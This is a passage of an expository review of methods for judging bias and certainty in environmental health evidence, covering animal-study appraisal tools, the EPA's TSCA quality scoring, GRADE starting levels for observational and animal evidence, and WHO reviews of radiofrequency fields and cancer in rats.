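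Missing information is a bigger obstacle to judging animal experiments than disagreement. In *A Systematic Review to Compare Chemical Hazard Predictions*, which compared tests on zebrafish embryos with tests on pregnant mammals, reviewers could not assess the risk of bias in about 75% of the studies. Six of the nine studies that Waspe and colleagues used did not report blinding or concealment.

Each program handles such gaps differently. SYRCLE's users rate them "unclear", while OHAT's users rate them on the worse side of the scale. IRIS reviewers consider what the researchers measured, since an unblinded technician has much more room for error in scoring behavior than in running an automated blood count. Waspe's reviewers accepted the omission in three of the six studies and marked down the other three. The IRIS approach makes the most sense of the findings on behavior and brain tissue,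 but it depends most on the reviewer's expertise.

The Navigation Guide's review of PFOA lowered its rating of the mammal evidence from "high" because of gaps in how studies reported allocation concealment and blinding, although some of the researchers may have done both without mentioning it.

### Bias and sensitivity

An animal study, like a cohort study, can be free of bias and still be unable to detect a harm. Female rats clear PFOA much faster than people do, so researchers could randomize pregnant rats perfectly, blind everyone, account for every pup, and still miss an effect that would appear in an animal that retains the chemical longer. The EPA's *Study sensitivity* (2016) defines sensitivity as a study's ability to detect a true effect. Sensitivity depends on the species and strain, the dose, whether exposure covers the vulnerable period, and how long researchers wait before looking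 for effects.

SYRCLE and OHAT ratings mostly leave out sensitivity, an experiment's ability to detect an effect that exists. OHAT considers the timing and duration of exposure later, when it judges how directly the evidence answers the question. IRIS reviewers rate sensitivity alongside bias, and four of their tool's nine domains are about it. They want to know whether a negative result means that the chemical is harmless or that the experiment could not have detected harm.

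*A comprehensive item bank of internal validity issues* (2024), a catalog of faults in cell studies, argues against rating sensitivity separately. It places many of the questions that other tools list under sensitivity within existing kinds of bias. Exposure that is too low or too short, for instance, goes under detection bias. Splitting one idea between two headings complicates a review and may lead reviewers to penalize a study twice for the same fault.

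The item bank leaves out the number of subjects because that is a matter of precision, whereas IRIS reviewers consider it under sensitivity. Group size affects whether a study can detect harm. If a chemical harms one rat in ten, a group of ten has a 35% chance of containing no affected rat, compared with about 0.5% for a group of 50.

Reviewers still have a good reason to rate bias and sensitivity separately. A finding of liver damage is less credible if the pathologist knew which rats were dosed. But if the rats developed the damage after only two weeks on a low dose, the evidence of harm is, if anything, stronger. Low sensitivity mainly weakens studies that found no harm, so a reviewer who combines it with bias in one grade may wrongly discount studies that did find harm.

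### Who paid for the study

Reviewers also disagree about whether to count a study's funding as a source of bias. The Navigation Guide does. Users of SYRCLE's tool can consider "inappropriate influence of funders" under other biases. SciRAP includes disclosure of funding among its reporting criteria. Cochrane recommends collecting information about funding without rating it.

In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 published animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A. More than 90% of the government-funded studies reported significant effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal was a party to the dispute, having published some of the low-dose findings, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

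Industry sponsorship doesn't always make results more favorable to the sponsor. In 2014 David Krauth, Lisa Bero and colleagues pooled 63 animal studies of how statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, affect clogged arteries. The average benefit was smaller in industry-sponsored studies (0.73 standard deviations) than in the others (1.99). This may be because a company that overrates a drug in mice could waste large sums on human trials. Randomization and blinding made no significant difference to the results, so a reviewer relying on those two items would have missed whatever separated the two groups of studies.

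Bero argued in 2013 that Cochrane's tool should include funding as a standard item. Jonathan Sterne, who helped develop Cochrane's tools, replied that funding is not itself a mechanism of bias, and that reviewers should rate whatever it changes in the study. Marking a study down for its funding as well would count the same bias twice, or penalize a study that the funding had not biased. The developers of ROBINS-E use the same reasoning.

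Sterne's argument works only if the other items cover every way a sponsor can influence a result, and the bisphenol A studies suggest that they don't. Vom Saal and Hughes noted that many of the studies that found no effect had used a strain of rat poorly suited to detecting effects of estrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A mimics. Such a study could still get perfect ratings for randomization, blinding and reporting. Rating sensitivity would catch the problem in any study, whoever paid for it.

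Under the National Toxicology Program's OHAT method, reviewers record a study's funding and consider it when they judge selective reporting, look for unpublished studies and try to explain conflicting results. They don't exclude studies because of their funding or rate it as a separate item. Because many journals now require a statement about conflicts of interest, a new study may look more compromised than an old one whose researchers never had to disclose anything, and reviewers have to allow for this.

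### Studies of cells

Tools for judging cell studies are newer than those for animal studies, but many of the faults they look for are similar. Researchers may fill the wells of a plate in a fixed order instead of at random, so that the treated cells differ from the untreated ones in density or in how many times the laboratory has regrown them. The National Toxicology Program adapted its bias questions for cell experiments and used them in a review of PFOA, PFOS and the immune system. SciRAP's version for cells has 23 criteria for reporting and 15 for methods. Roth, Zilliacus and Beronius (2021), in *Development of the SciRAP Approach for Evaluating the Reliability and Relevance*, judged relevance to people separately. A third tool, INVITES-IN, covers ten kinds of bias.

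Relevance matters more in cell studies than in most animal studies. Reviewers often use cell data to decide whether an effect seen in people or animals is biologically plausible. WHO advises them to check how well the cells and doses match the living body, as well as how carefully researchers ran the experiment.

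## Numerical quality scores under the US chemicals law

In 2018 the EPA office that evaluates chemicals in commerce adopted a method that came close to judging a study by its score alone, a practice SciRAP's developers warn against. Reviewers graded each study on about two dozen criteria and averaged the grades, but excluded any study that failed even one criterion.

### What the law requires

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and overhauled it in 2016. According to the EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), the agency must determine whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk to health or the environment under its "conditions of use". It must account for people who are unusually exposed or susceptible, and can't consider costs at this stage. The law allowed three years for each of the first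 ten evaluations, with another 20 to follow.

The law also requires the EPA to base its decisions on the "weight of the scientific evidence". In a 2017 rule, the agency defined this as "a systematic review method" that uses a pre-established protocol to evaluate each stream of evidence and integrate the streams. This definition makes integrating the streams part of systematic review, while other groups treat it as a separate, later step.

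The definition probably also explains why the EPA applied systematic review to subjects that OHAT and the Navigation Guide leave out, such as how a chemical breaks down in water or how much of it escapes from a factory.

### How reviewers scored a study

The EPA's *Application of Systematic Review in TSCA Risk Evaluations* (2018) gave reviewers a separate form for each kind of data. The form for animal experiments had 24 "metrics", from the purity of the chemical to the choice of statistical test. Reviewers graded each metric 1 (high confidence), 2 (medium), 3 (low) or 4 (unacceptable). A 2 meant minor problems unlikely to affect the results much, and a 3 meant problems likely to affect them substantially.

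Seven metrics that the EPA considered critical counted double, so the weights added up to 31. Three of the seven were whether the paper clearly identified the chemical, the doses and the animals. Randomization and blinding counted only once. Reviewers then calculated an average:

Overall score = sum of (grade × weight) ÷ sum of weights

The resulting score ran from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The EPA divided this range into three roughly equal parts, with "high" quality below 1.7, "medium" from 1.7 to just under 2.3, and "low" from 2.3 upward. It offered no evidence that studies on opposite sides of a cut-off differ in how often they are right.

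The guidance gives the example of an imaginary animal study whose weighted grades add up to 59. Dividing by 31 gives a score of 1.9, or "medium". The study got a 3 on four metrics, including randomization and blinding. By the EPA's definitions, each 3 meant a problem likely to have changed the results substantially, yet "medium" was supposed to mean only "possible" deficiencies.

The example for human studies shows how easily rounding could change a study's rating. Its weighted grades add up to 8.47 and its weights to 5, so dividing the first by the second gives a score of 1.694. Under the stated rule, any score below 1.7 is "high", but the EPA rounded the score to 1.7 and rated the study "medium".

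### Three invented studies

Suppose three laboratories test whether breathing a solvent damages rats' livers. Each study gets a 1 on every metric except the ones listed here:

| Study | Faults | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No sign that researchers assigned the rats at random or blinded the pathologist (3 on each) | 35 ÷ 31 = 1.13 | High |
| B | Rather short exposure and rather small groups (3 on each) | 35 ÷ 31 = 1.13 | High |
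| C | No information on how researchers stored the solvent (4) | Not calculated | Unacceptable |

The pathologist in study A may have seen damage that wasn't there, and study B may have missed real damage. If A found liver damage and B found none, these faults could explain the disagreement, but a reader who saw only the scores would think that two equally good studies had contradicted each other. Averaging also allows a study with many poor scores to rate "high". A study could get a 3 on ten of the 17 ordinary metrics, including randomization and blinding, and still rate "high" if it got a 1 on every other metric, because 51 ÷ 31 = 1.65.

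Study C is the best of the three. If its researchers measured the solvent in the cage air every day, how they stored it hardly matters. But the EPA listed failure to report how researchers had prepared and stored the test substance as a "serious flaw", and one serious flaw made a study unacceptable. If reviewers had averaged in the 4 like any other grade, study C would have scored 34 ÷ 31 = 1.10, better than A or B.

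The guidance let reviewers change the calculated quality level in writing if they had a compelling reason, and the EPA might still use an unacceptable study "qualitatively" in particular cases. But the guidance defined serious study flaws under each of the 24 metrics. If a typical study had a 2% chance of failing each metric, and the chances were independent, about 38% of studies would fail at least one.

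### The case for a uniform score

The EPA wanted scoring to make reviews consistent and transparent, and said that the numbers were not meant to imply precision. It considered existing tools, including OHAT's, but did not adopt them because they didn't cover exposure or the fate of chemicals in the environment. Averaging had a partial precedent in a European Commission tool for rating toxicology studies, which let reviewers adjust a calculated score in the same way.

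The chemical industry also favors uniformity. Writing for the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, Suzanne Hartigan argued in *Systematic Review?* that the 2016 amendments require a more standardized and efficient process for choosing, evaluating and regulating chemicals. Companies have good reason to want the same fault to count equally against their own studies and those from universities. The EPA said that studies that did not follow official test guidelines would not automatically rank lower. But a form that penalizes missing details probably favors the long reports that companies write for regulators over short journal articles.

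The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, objected in 2018 that the law doesn't let the EPA exclude any reasonably available information. It called the weights "flatly arbitrary".

In *Assessing risk of bias in human environmental epidemiology studies using three tools*, Eick, Goin and three colleagues (2020) tested the EPA's TSCA form on 15 human studies from the Navigation Guide's review of PBDE flame retardants and children's IQ and attention disorders. Two reviewers rated all 15 with OHAT's tool, then with the tool from the EPA's IRIS program, and then with the TSCA form.

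| Tool | Average time per study | Agreement between reviewers (kappa) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHAT | 20 minutes | 0.56 | All 15 studies stay in the review |
| IRIS | 32 minutes | 0.58 | 13 rated "low", two "uninformative" |
| TSCA | 40 minutes | 0.54 | All 15 "unacceptable" |

All 15 studies failed the TSCA form on the same metric, statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The only grades for this metric were "medium" and "unacceptable". To get a "medium", a study needed enough participants to detect an effect, or a reported power of at least 80%. Most of the 15 were fairly small, and none reported a power calculation. A small study is imprecise, but its size doesn't make it biased, and reviewers can pool several small studies into a precise estimate. The San Francisco team had done this with some of these same studies.

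Scoring didn't make the reviewers more consistent either. Their agreement was about the same with all three tools, and the TSCA form took the longest even though they used it last, when they knew the studies best.

The test was small, and the team had a stake in the result because it included Tracey Woodruff of the Navigation Guide. The reviewers followed each tool's instructions strictly, and a looser reading of the IRIS instructions restored ten of the 15 studies. The EPA's own reviewers did not exclude all human studies, and their draft evaluation of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, pooled human studies of three cancers. Even so, the test shows that a careful reader of the TSCA form could exclude all the human evidence on a hazard for which another group had rated the evidence "sufficient".

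### The National Academies' review

The EPA asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review its method. In *The Use of Systematic Review in EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act* (2021), the committee examined the 2018 guidance, public comments, the draft evaluation of trichloroethylene and the evaluation of another solvent, 1-bromopropane. Four members rated the hazard part of the trichloroethylene draft with AMSTAR-2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews. All four answered "yes" on only one item, whether the review had framed its question properly. They gave two others a partial yes and the rest a no. The resulting rating was "Critically Low" confidence, which means that readers should not rely on the review.

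The committee concluded that the process was not "comprehensive, workable, objective, and transparent", the standards the EPA had asked it to apply. It praised some of the work, including the wide literature search. But the draft did not explain how the EPA had chosen 119 animal and mechanistic studies from the 180 studies it took forward, and some studies' scores changed between documents without explanation.

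The exposure estimates were even less systematic. To estimate exposure from hoof polish for horses, the EPA assumed that people use it like shoe polish, in a barn the size of a garage. Its data on how people use consumer products were more than 30 years old.

The committee cited research showing that quality scores do not separate good studies from bad ones, and that their relationship to study results is unpredictable. It also objected that the scoring form mixed questions about bias with questions about relevance and reporting. An exposure model could earn a top grade for reliability solely because a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

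The EPA also used numbers to combine the streams of evidence. To decide whether trichloroethylene causes fetal heart defects, it gave each line of evidence plus or minus signs. Human studies got one plus, mechanistic studies two pluses and animal inhalation studies a minus. The EPA then converted the signs into numbers, with two pluses worth 2, and averaged them. The result was a plus, which it read as positive evidence that the solvent may cause heart defects. Its 2016 guidance on weighing ecological evidence had recommended symbols because people would be less tempted to add them up.

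The committee told the EPA to stop using numerical scores and to judge each source of bias separately, as OHAT and the Navigation Guide do. It recommended standard descriptors for the strength of the evidence, like those in the EPA's own assessments of air pollutants, with a written explanation of each judgment. It also wanted a handbook for the whole process.

The committee's advice on exclusion is less clear-cut. It said that the EPA should not exclude studies for bias, poor quality or poor reporting, but also that any fatal flaw belongs in the inclusion criteria, which reviewers set before they appraise any studies. The EPA had also published its list of serious flaws in advance, but its 2018 form had dozens of them, many of them just missing details. With a short list of fatal flaws, reviewers have to justify each one. The committee was right on that point, and under its approach study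 C would have stayed in the review.

The committee acknowledged that the statutory deadlines had made the job harder. But it partly blamed the EPA's decision to build a largely new method when others were available.

### The EPA's revisions

The EPA had started changing the form before the National Academies committee reported. In August 2020 it showed the committee a poster of planned changes to the animal and cell metrics, including clearer wording, fewer grades for simple questions and stricter criteria for the best and worst grades. These changes would have fixed problems with the scoring system but kept the system in place.

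In December 2021 the agency published a draft of a new protocol. Its outside advisers, the Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, reviewed the draft at a public meeting in April 2022 and considered it an improvement. Critics replied that the draft still used a score. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with "high", "medium" and "low" doesn't resolve the National Academies' objection if reviewers still follow a formula to combine the separate grades into an overall grade, because Studies A and B would still get the same overall grade.

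Publishing any protocol improved on the first ten evaluations. *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation* (2022) reports that the EPA had named a prespecified protocol as part of its method but published none for those ten.

### The rule changes and changes back

The definition of "weight of scientific evidence" has also been in dispute. In its 2024 rule, the EPA rewrote its evaluation procedures, partly so that it could adopt new scientific methods without amending the rule each time. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that the agency deleted the definitions of "weight of scientific evidence" and "best available science" and said it would still meet those requirements of the law.

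In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to restore the first of these definitions. The proposal would also let the agency leave out exposures that it regulates under other laws, according to Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026*. The comment period closed on November 7, 2025. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, a law firm's guide, gives April 2026 as the EPA's target for a final rule. The 2024 rule applies until a final version takes effect.

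Restoring the definition wouldn't by itself bring back scores. The EPA wrote both its 2018 scoring system and its 2021 replacement while the 2017 definition was in force, so the wording evidently allows either. But restoring it would put the promise of a "pre-established protocol" back into the regulation, where anyone challenging an evaluation could cite it.

Such challenges are common. A federal appeals court sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures unregulated (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026). In September 2026, another appeals court sided with industry and struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk on which it was based (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

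Reports in June 2026 described a faster approach to reviewing studies at the EPA, which faces a court deadline at the end of the year. A shorter form would help a little. At the speeds Eick and colleagues recorded, appraising the 180 trichloroethylene studies would take a reviewer about 120 hours with the TSCA form and 60 with OHAT's. The National Academies committee thought the EPA could save more work at the start, because its loosely framed questions had let in many possibly irrelevant studies that reviewers then had to grade.

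## Where observational and animal evidence starts on the scale

Once reviewers have judged the individual studies, they rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence for each outcome. The rating starts at a level that depends on the kind of study, and reviewers then lower or raise it for the eight reasons in the GRADE system. They seldom move it far, so the starting level often determines the final one. The National Toxicology Program tells its reviewers to rate down for risk of bias only if most studies have a substantial problem, and Lam and colleagues changed a rating only when they had a compelling reason.

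In the Navigation Guide's review of PFOA and birth weight, the human evidence started at "moderate" and the reviewers found no reason to upgrade or downgrade it. They rated it "sufficient" and therefore classified PFOA as "known to be toxic". Under standard GRADE, the evidence would have started at "low", and the same judgments would have left it there. Few people would call low-certainty evidence "sufficient", and without that rating the reviewers would have classified PFOA as "probably toxic".

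### Six rules for human studies

In standard GRADE, randomized trials start at high and observational studies at low. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, a guide to the essentials of the system, give residual confounding as the reason. Even after researchers adjust for age, smoking and income, the groups they compare may still differ in ways that nobody measured. Reviewers of environmental hazards have often chosen other starting points:

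| Rule | Where human observational studies start |
|---|---|
| Standard GRADE | Low |
| GRADE with the ROBINS-I bias tool | High, usually followed by two levels down because nobody randomized the participants |
| Navigation Guide | Moderate |
| OHAT | Very low to moderate, depending on the design |
| WHO air quality guidelines (2021) | Moderate |
| WHO review of noise and heart disease | High for cohort and case-control studies, low for cross-sectional studies, very low for ecological studies |

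Cross-sectional studies measure exposure and disease at the same time, and ecological studies compare whole populations, such as towns. IARC does not assign evidence a starting level based on study design, according to *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews*.

OHAT's reviewers look for four features in a study:

- The researchers controlled the exposure.
- The exposure came before the outcome.
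- The researchers recorded the outcome for each individual, not as an average for a population.
- There was a comparison group.

Studies with all four features start at high, and each missing feature lowers the starting level by one. Observational studies lack controlled exposure, so they can't start above moderate. A prospective cohort study, in which researchers measure exposure and then wait to see who falls ill, usually has the other three features. If researchers take people's blood and ask about their asthma on the same day, they can't tell whether the exposure or the asthma came first, so the study starts at low. Some of the PFOA studies measured the chemical in cord blood at birth, and OHAT's reviewers could start those at low, too.

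At this stage reviewers check only whether a feature is present. They consider how suitable the comparison group was later, under risk of bias.

Standard GRADE makes no such distinctions between observational designs. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* criticizes it for starting a cross-sectional study at the same level as a controlled interrupted time series, in which researchers track an outcome before and after a change and compare it with a group that had no change. The time series is much better at showing cause and effect.

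Partly in response to such complaints, the GRADE Working Group began to let observational studies start at high certainty if reviewers assess bias with a rigorous tool. At first it recognized only ROBINS-I, which assesses studies of treatments and was later adapted for exposures as ROBINS-E. *GRADE Guidelines* says the advantage is a common scale of bias for trials and observational studies. In practice, reviewers then lower the rating by two levels for the lack of randomization, unless the study design itself reduces confounding and selection bias. *Intake of dietary fats and fatty acids*, a review of diet and diabetes, states the rule this way.

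The working group for WHO's air quality guidelines also worried about unmeasured confounding and started observational evidence at moderate rather than high (Pérez Velasco and Jarosińska, 2022, *Update of the WHO global air quality guidelines*). It changed some later steps too. Reviewers judge inconsistency with an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true effect in about four out of five new settings. They judge whether an effect is large with the E-value, which measures how well a result stands up to unmeasured confounding.

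These WHO ratings describe certainty about the size of an association, not whether the pollutant causes the disease. The experts had already considered causation when choosing which diseases to review, by taking account of other scientific bodies' conclusions.

*WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, a review of noise and cardiovascular disease for another set of WHO guidelines, started cohort studies one level higher than the air quality group did. It also rated evidence up if the relative risk was at least 1.5, whereas GRADE's usual threshold for a large effect is 2, but it rated evidence down if it came from a single study.

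### Eight cohorts under each rule

Suppose researchers have run eight prospective cohort studies of a metal-cleaning solvent and kidney disease, covering 60,000 workers in eight countries. They measured the solvent in the air before anyone fell ill and adjusted for age, smoking and diabetes. Compared with the least exposed quarter of workers, the rate of kidney disease was 1.2 times as high in the second quarter, 1.4 times in the third and 1.6 times in the most exposed quarter (95% CI 1.4 to 1.8). The results agree closely across studies, and nobody seems to have withheld any.

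Apart from the lack of randomization, reviewers have no reason to rate this evidence down. The confidence interval is narrow, for instance, with an upper limit 1.3 times the lower one. OHAT's reviewers worry about imprecision when that ratio is at least ten. Under every rule, reviewers can rate the evidence up one level because the disease becomes steadily more common as exposure rises.

The last column of the table assumes a less fortunate version, in which the researchers measured the solvent so crudely that reviewers take off one level for bias:

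| Rule | Start | Final rating, sound studies | Final rating, crude exposure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRADE | Low | Moderate | Low |
| GRADE with ROBINS-I | High | Moderate | Low |
| Navigation Guide | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| OHAT | Moderate | High | Moderate or high |
| WHO air quality | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| WHO noise | High | High | High |

The sound studies end at moderate or high, and the flawed ones anywhere from low to high. A strict GRADE reviewer could rate the flawed ones very low, because Guyatt and colleagues reserve upgrades for rigorous studies. OHAT's reviewers could rate the evidence higher, because they can add a level when results agree across dissimilar populations, and eight countries might count as dissimilar. Standard GRADE lacks this upgrade.

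Both versions of GRADE give the same ratings, although one starts two levels above the other. Guyatt and colleagues say the ratings should match. But they match only if reviewers take off the full two levels for the lack of randomization. If reviewers decide that the researchers dealt with most of the confounding and take off only one level, sound studies reach high.

### Does a low start count confounding twice?

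One objection to starting observational studies at a low rating is that reviewers penalize them twice for confounding. The studies start two levels below trials because of confounding, and if reviewers then mark it as a serious problem on a risk-of-bias form, the rating falls again, to very low.

Guyatt and colleagues rightly separate the two deductions. Observational evidence starts low because confounding can remain even after good adjustment, and reviewers deduct further only when researchers failed to take precautions they could have taken. Reviewers can fairly mark down a kidney disease study further if the team never asked about diabetes, but not merely because some unmeasured factor might remain, since the low start already accounts for that.

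OHAT has a smaller version of the same problem. Under its handbook, reviewers may not rate down twice for what is essentially one limitation, but a cohort study already starts one level lower because its exposure is uncontrolled.

Starting at high and putting all the confounding into the bias assessment should remove the duplication, but reviewers don't apply the rule consistently. *Clinical outcomes of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist therapy in kidney transplant recipients* describes a review that used ROBINS-I but started at low, so any deduction for ordinary confounding would count it twice. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme* also used ROBINS-I but started at high, with no automatic deduction. So did *Leisure-time and occupational physical activity and risk of cardiovascular disease incidence*, which also allowed upgrades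 for a large effect or a dose-response gradient. Two teams that agree on every fault in a set of cohort studies could therefore publish ratings two levels apart.

### Can observational evidence reach "high"?

Under standard GRADE, observational evidence needs two upgrades and no downgrades to be rated high. A relative risk above 5 can justify both upgrades. A relative risk above 2 justifies one, and a dose-response gradient can justify the other. For a hazard that raises risk by 60%, like the invented solvent, reviewers would need both a dose-response gradient and confounding that would make the observed effect smaller.

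Many environmental hazards have effects of that size or smaller, so the National Toxicology Program doesn't apply GRADE's numerical thresholds automatically. A small average change in blood pressure, or in IQ from lead exposure, can push many people in a large population past a dangerous level.

*The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews* cites a survey by Song and colleagues, who found that reviewers in environmental health generally rated evidence low or very low. *Occupational Benzene Exposure and Risk of Male Genital Cancers* follows the usual practice of starting observational evidence at low, but warns that this approach may undervalue good studies in workplaces, where trials often aren't feasible.

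Standard GRADE starts even a flawless cohort study of a solvent at "low" certainty, before reviewers consider upgrades. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes randomized trials of compression stockings on long flights. Reviewers gave the trials' evidence on swollen legs the same rating because nobody had validated the way the researchers measured swelling or blinded the people measuring it.

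But there are good reasons not to start observational evidence at high, a rating that implies new research is very unlikely to change reviewers' minds. If the Navigation Guide's reviewers had rated the human studies of PFOA high in 2014, Verner and colleagues' work on kidney filtration would have undermined the rating within a year.

The PFOA case also weakens the argument for the upgrade that raises the invented cohorts' rating to high under three of the rules. A confounder linked to exposure can itself produce a gradient, as kidney filtration did in Verner's simulation.

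The same could happen with the solvent. Suppose it is harmless, but some workers take a painkiller that triples their rate of kidney disease. If 10% of the least exposed quarter take it, and 22%, 34% and 46% of the next three quarters, the researchers will find rate ratios of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 compared with the least exposed quarter.

This explanation would have to hold in all eight countries, which is harder to believe. Agreement across very different populations therefore protects against confounding better than a smooth gradient does, so OHAT has good reason to reward it. This protection fails when the same bias operates everywhere, as bias from kidney filtration probably does.

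Confounding is a minor problem in some observational studies. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went to hospital with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforation. The study had no comparison group, but Guyatt and colleagues accept it as high-certainty evidence because hardly anyone has a perforated bowel in a given month without a cause such as a colonoscopy.

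OHAT's handbook has a similar case. Doctors noticed that several teenage girls and very young women had the same rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, and investigators traced it to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen their mothers had taken during pregnancy. OHAT allows an extra upgrade for evidence like this, even if the studies are small.

GRADE's developers also make an exception for prognosis, where reviewers ask what will happen to a group of patients and don't need to establish the cause. Observational studies of prognosis start at high.

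Study design is a rough substitute for what matters, which is how likely it is that some other cause explains the result. Researchers can sometimes judge this well without randomizing. *Systems for rating bodies of evidence used in systematic reviews* mentions difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in one group with the change in another. If a factory closes in one town but not in the next, researchers can compare how much asthma fell in each, and a constant difference in income between the towns will not bias the comparison.

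Moderate seems the most defensible starting level for ordinary cohort studies. It leaves room for good evidence to reach high without assuming that researchers have dealt with every confounder. Reviewers should be slow to add a level for an exposure-response gradient if they can name a confounder that would rise with exposure.

Nobody has shown that one starting level gives more accurate ratings than another. Showing this would require comparing ratings with the results of later, better studies. The National Toxicology Program acknowledged in 2019 that empirical tests of GRADE in environmental health were still limited.

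### From rodents to people

Animal experiments start at high in all the main systems because researchers control the exposure. Morgan and colleagues start randomized experiments at high. OHAT's reviewers do so for any experiment with controlled exposure and account for missing randomization later, as a risk of bias. The difference matters because most papers on animal experiments don't report randomization.

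The systems differ most on indirectness, GRADE's term for evidence that doesn't quite match the question. Morgan and colleagues expect reviewers, as a rule, to take off a level when the question is about people and the evidence comes from animals. *Effect of Ghrelin on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a review of a hormone as a possible treatment for heart failure, reports taking off a level from all its rodent evidence by default.

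*Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* gives an example on probiotics for pancreatitis. The animal evidence on deaths started at high certainty. Reviewers lowered it two levels for risk of bias and imprecision and one more for indirectness, to very low.

Toxicologists have mostly rejected automatically rating evidence down because it comes from animals. Koustas and colleagues decided against it before their PFOA review, reasoning that people are at least as sensitive to chemicals as animals are. They would have made an exception for an animal that was biologically unsuitable for the outcome.

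OHAT's reviewers assume that results in ordinary mammals are relevant to people unless they find compelling evidence otherwise. They generally rate evidence down a level if it comes from birds, fish or genetically modified rodents. They don't rate it down for high doses, because they compare doses with human exposure only after deciding whether the substance is a hazard. They count feeding, inhalation and skin contact as direct, but are more likely to rate evidence down a level for injection into the abdomen.

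The Navigation Guide's reviewers rated the evidence from mouse studies of PFOA as moderate, after taking off one level for risk of bias. The usual GRADE deduction for species would have lowered it to low. OHAT's reviewers would take off nothing for species, and they might have added back the level lost for risk of bias, because pups weighed less as the dose rose.

The two practices differ partly because reviewers ask different questions. Reviewers of a heart drug want to know whether it will help patients, and a drug that works in mice may do nothing for people. For a pollutant, the question is whether it can harm anyone, and reviewers who discount animal evidence too heavily may miss a hazard until people fall ill.

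Toxicologists also make a similar argument to the one about confounding. Under the Navigation Guide's rules, a chemical can never be rated "known to be toxic" on animal evidence alone, however strong. Reviewers therefore already allow for differences between species when they combine the human and animal ratings, and deducting for those differences earlier would count them twice.

This argument holds only if reviewers later allow for the difference between species, and not every framework explains how. Senerth, Tangri and colleagues, in *Systematic Review Methods in Environmental Health*, found that nine of the 14 systematic review frameworks they studied described how to integrate human data with animal or cell data. A team that has no method for integration and makes no deduction for species would be treating animal results as if they came from people.

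The assumption that people are at least as sensitive as animals also doesn't hold in every case. Some chemicals cause kidney tumors in male rats through a protein that people don't make, so those tumors are weak evidence of human risk. The National Toxicology Program acknowledges that it is often very difficult to judge whether an effect in animals is relevant to humans, and that there is little empirical evidence to go on. Its rule allows for exceptions, but reviewers have to know enough about the biology to recognize them.

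## When reviewers disagree on the same studies: radiofrequency fields

Two teams graded the same animal studies of radiofrequency fields, the electromagnetic fields that mobile phones, base stations and broadcast transmitters emit. They used the same grading system and started the studies at the same level, but their final ratings were two levels apart. In 2025 a team working for WHO rated the evidence that these fields cause two kinds of tumor in male rats "high". In 2026 staff of Germany's radiation protection office rated it "low". The German team had pooled the studies into a single estimate, which the WHO team had declined to do.

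### Twelve reviews for one report

WHO sets out its view of a hazard in reports called Environmental Health Criteria. Its last one on the fields relevant to mobile phones came out in 1993. *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025), by BERENIS, the Swiss expert group on electromagnetic fields, describes the preparations for the next one. In 2018 WHO polled more than 300 researchers on which health effects mattered most, and later it advertised ten review topics. More than 80 scientists published protocols and then, between 2023 and 2025, 12 reviews. Nobody completed the review of heat effects.

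The twelve reviews cover cancer, fertility, pregnancy, cognition, symptoms such as headache, and oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage in cells. Each includes between five and 215 studies. Reviewers pooled results in all of them except the review of cancer in animals.

A 21-member group led by the German epidemiologist Hajo Zeeb has the job of turning the reviews into the report. The group was still writing in January 2026, according to *They Kept Telling Us What To Do* (2026), an article in Microwave News, a newsletter that has long criticized the project.

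### How the animal team reached "high"

Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, found 52 eligible studies among 4,350 database records. In the abstract, they report 20 long-term bioassays, in which researchers expose animals for about two years, most of a rat's life, and then look for tumors. In the text, they list only ten. Of the other 42 studies, 24 tested whether the fields promote tumors in animals that also received a known carcinogen, and 18 used animals prone to cancer.

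The team used OHAT's tool and rated 45 of the studies at low risk of bias in most respects. It judged them too different to pool because they varied in species, strain, sex, type of signal and length of exposure.

The team then concluded that the fields had an effect, "regardless of null outcomes in other studies", if at least one exposed group in one study had significantly more tumors of some type than the controls, or if tumors increased significantly with dose. The evidence for each organ started with a rating of high. The team lowered the rating one level for four organs or tissues because it couldn't explain why the studies disagreed, and kept it at high for the heart and the brain.

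Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) counted the bioassays behind each rating in its *Spotlight on "Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer"* (2025):

| Tumor site | Long-term bioassays | Bioassays with a significant increase or upward trend | Team's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (schwannoma) | 3 | 2 | High |
| Brain (glioma) | 5 | 2 | High |
| Lymphoma | 6 | 1 | Moderate |
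| Adrenal gland | 5 | 1 | Moderate |
| Liver | 5 | 1 | Moderate |
| Lung | 2 | 1 | Moderate |

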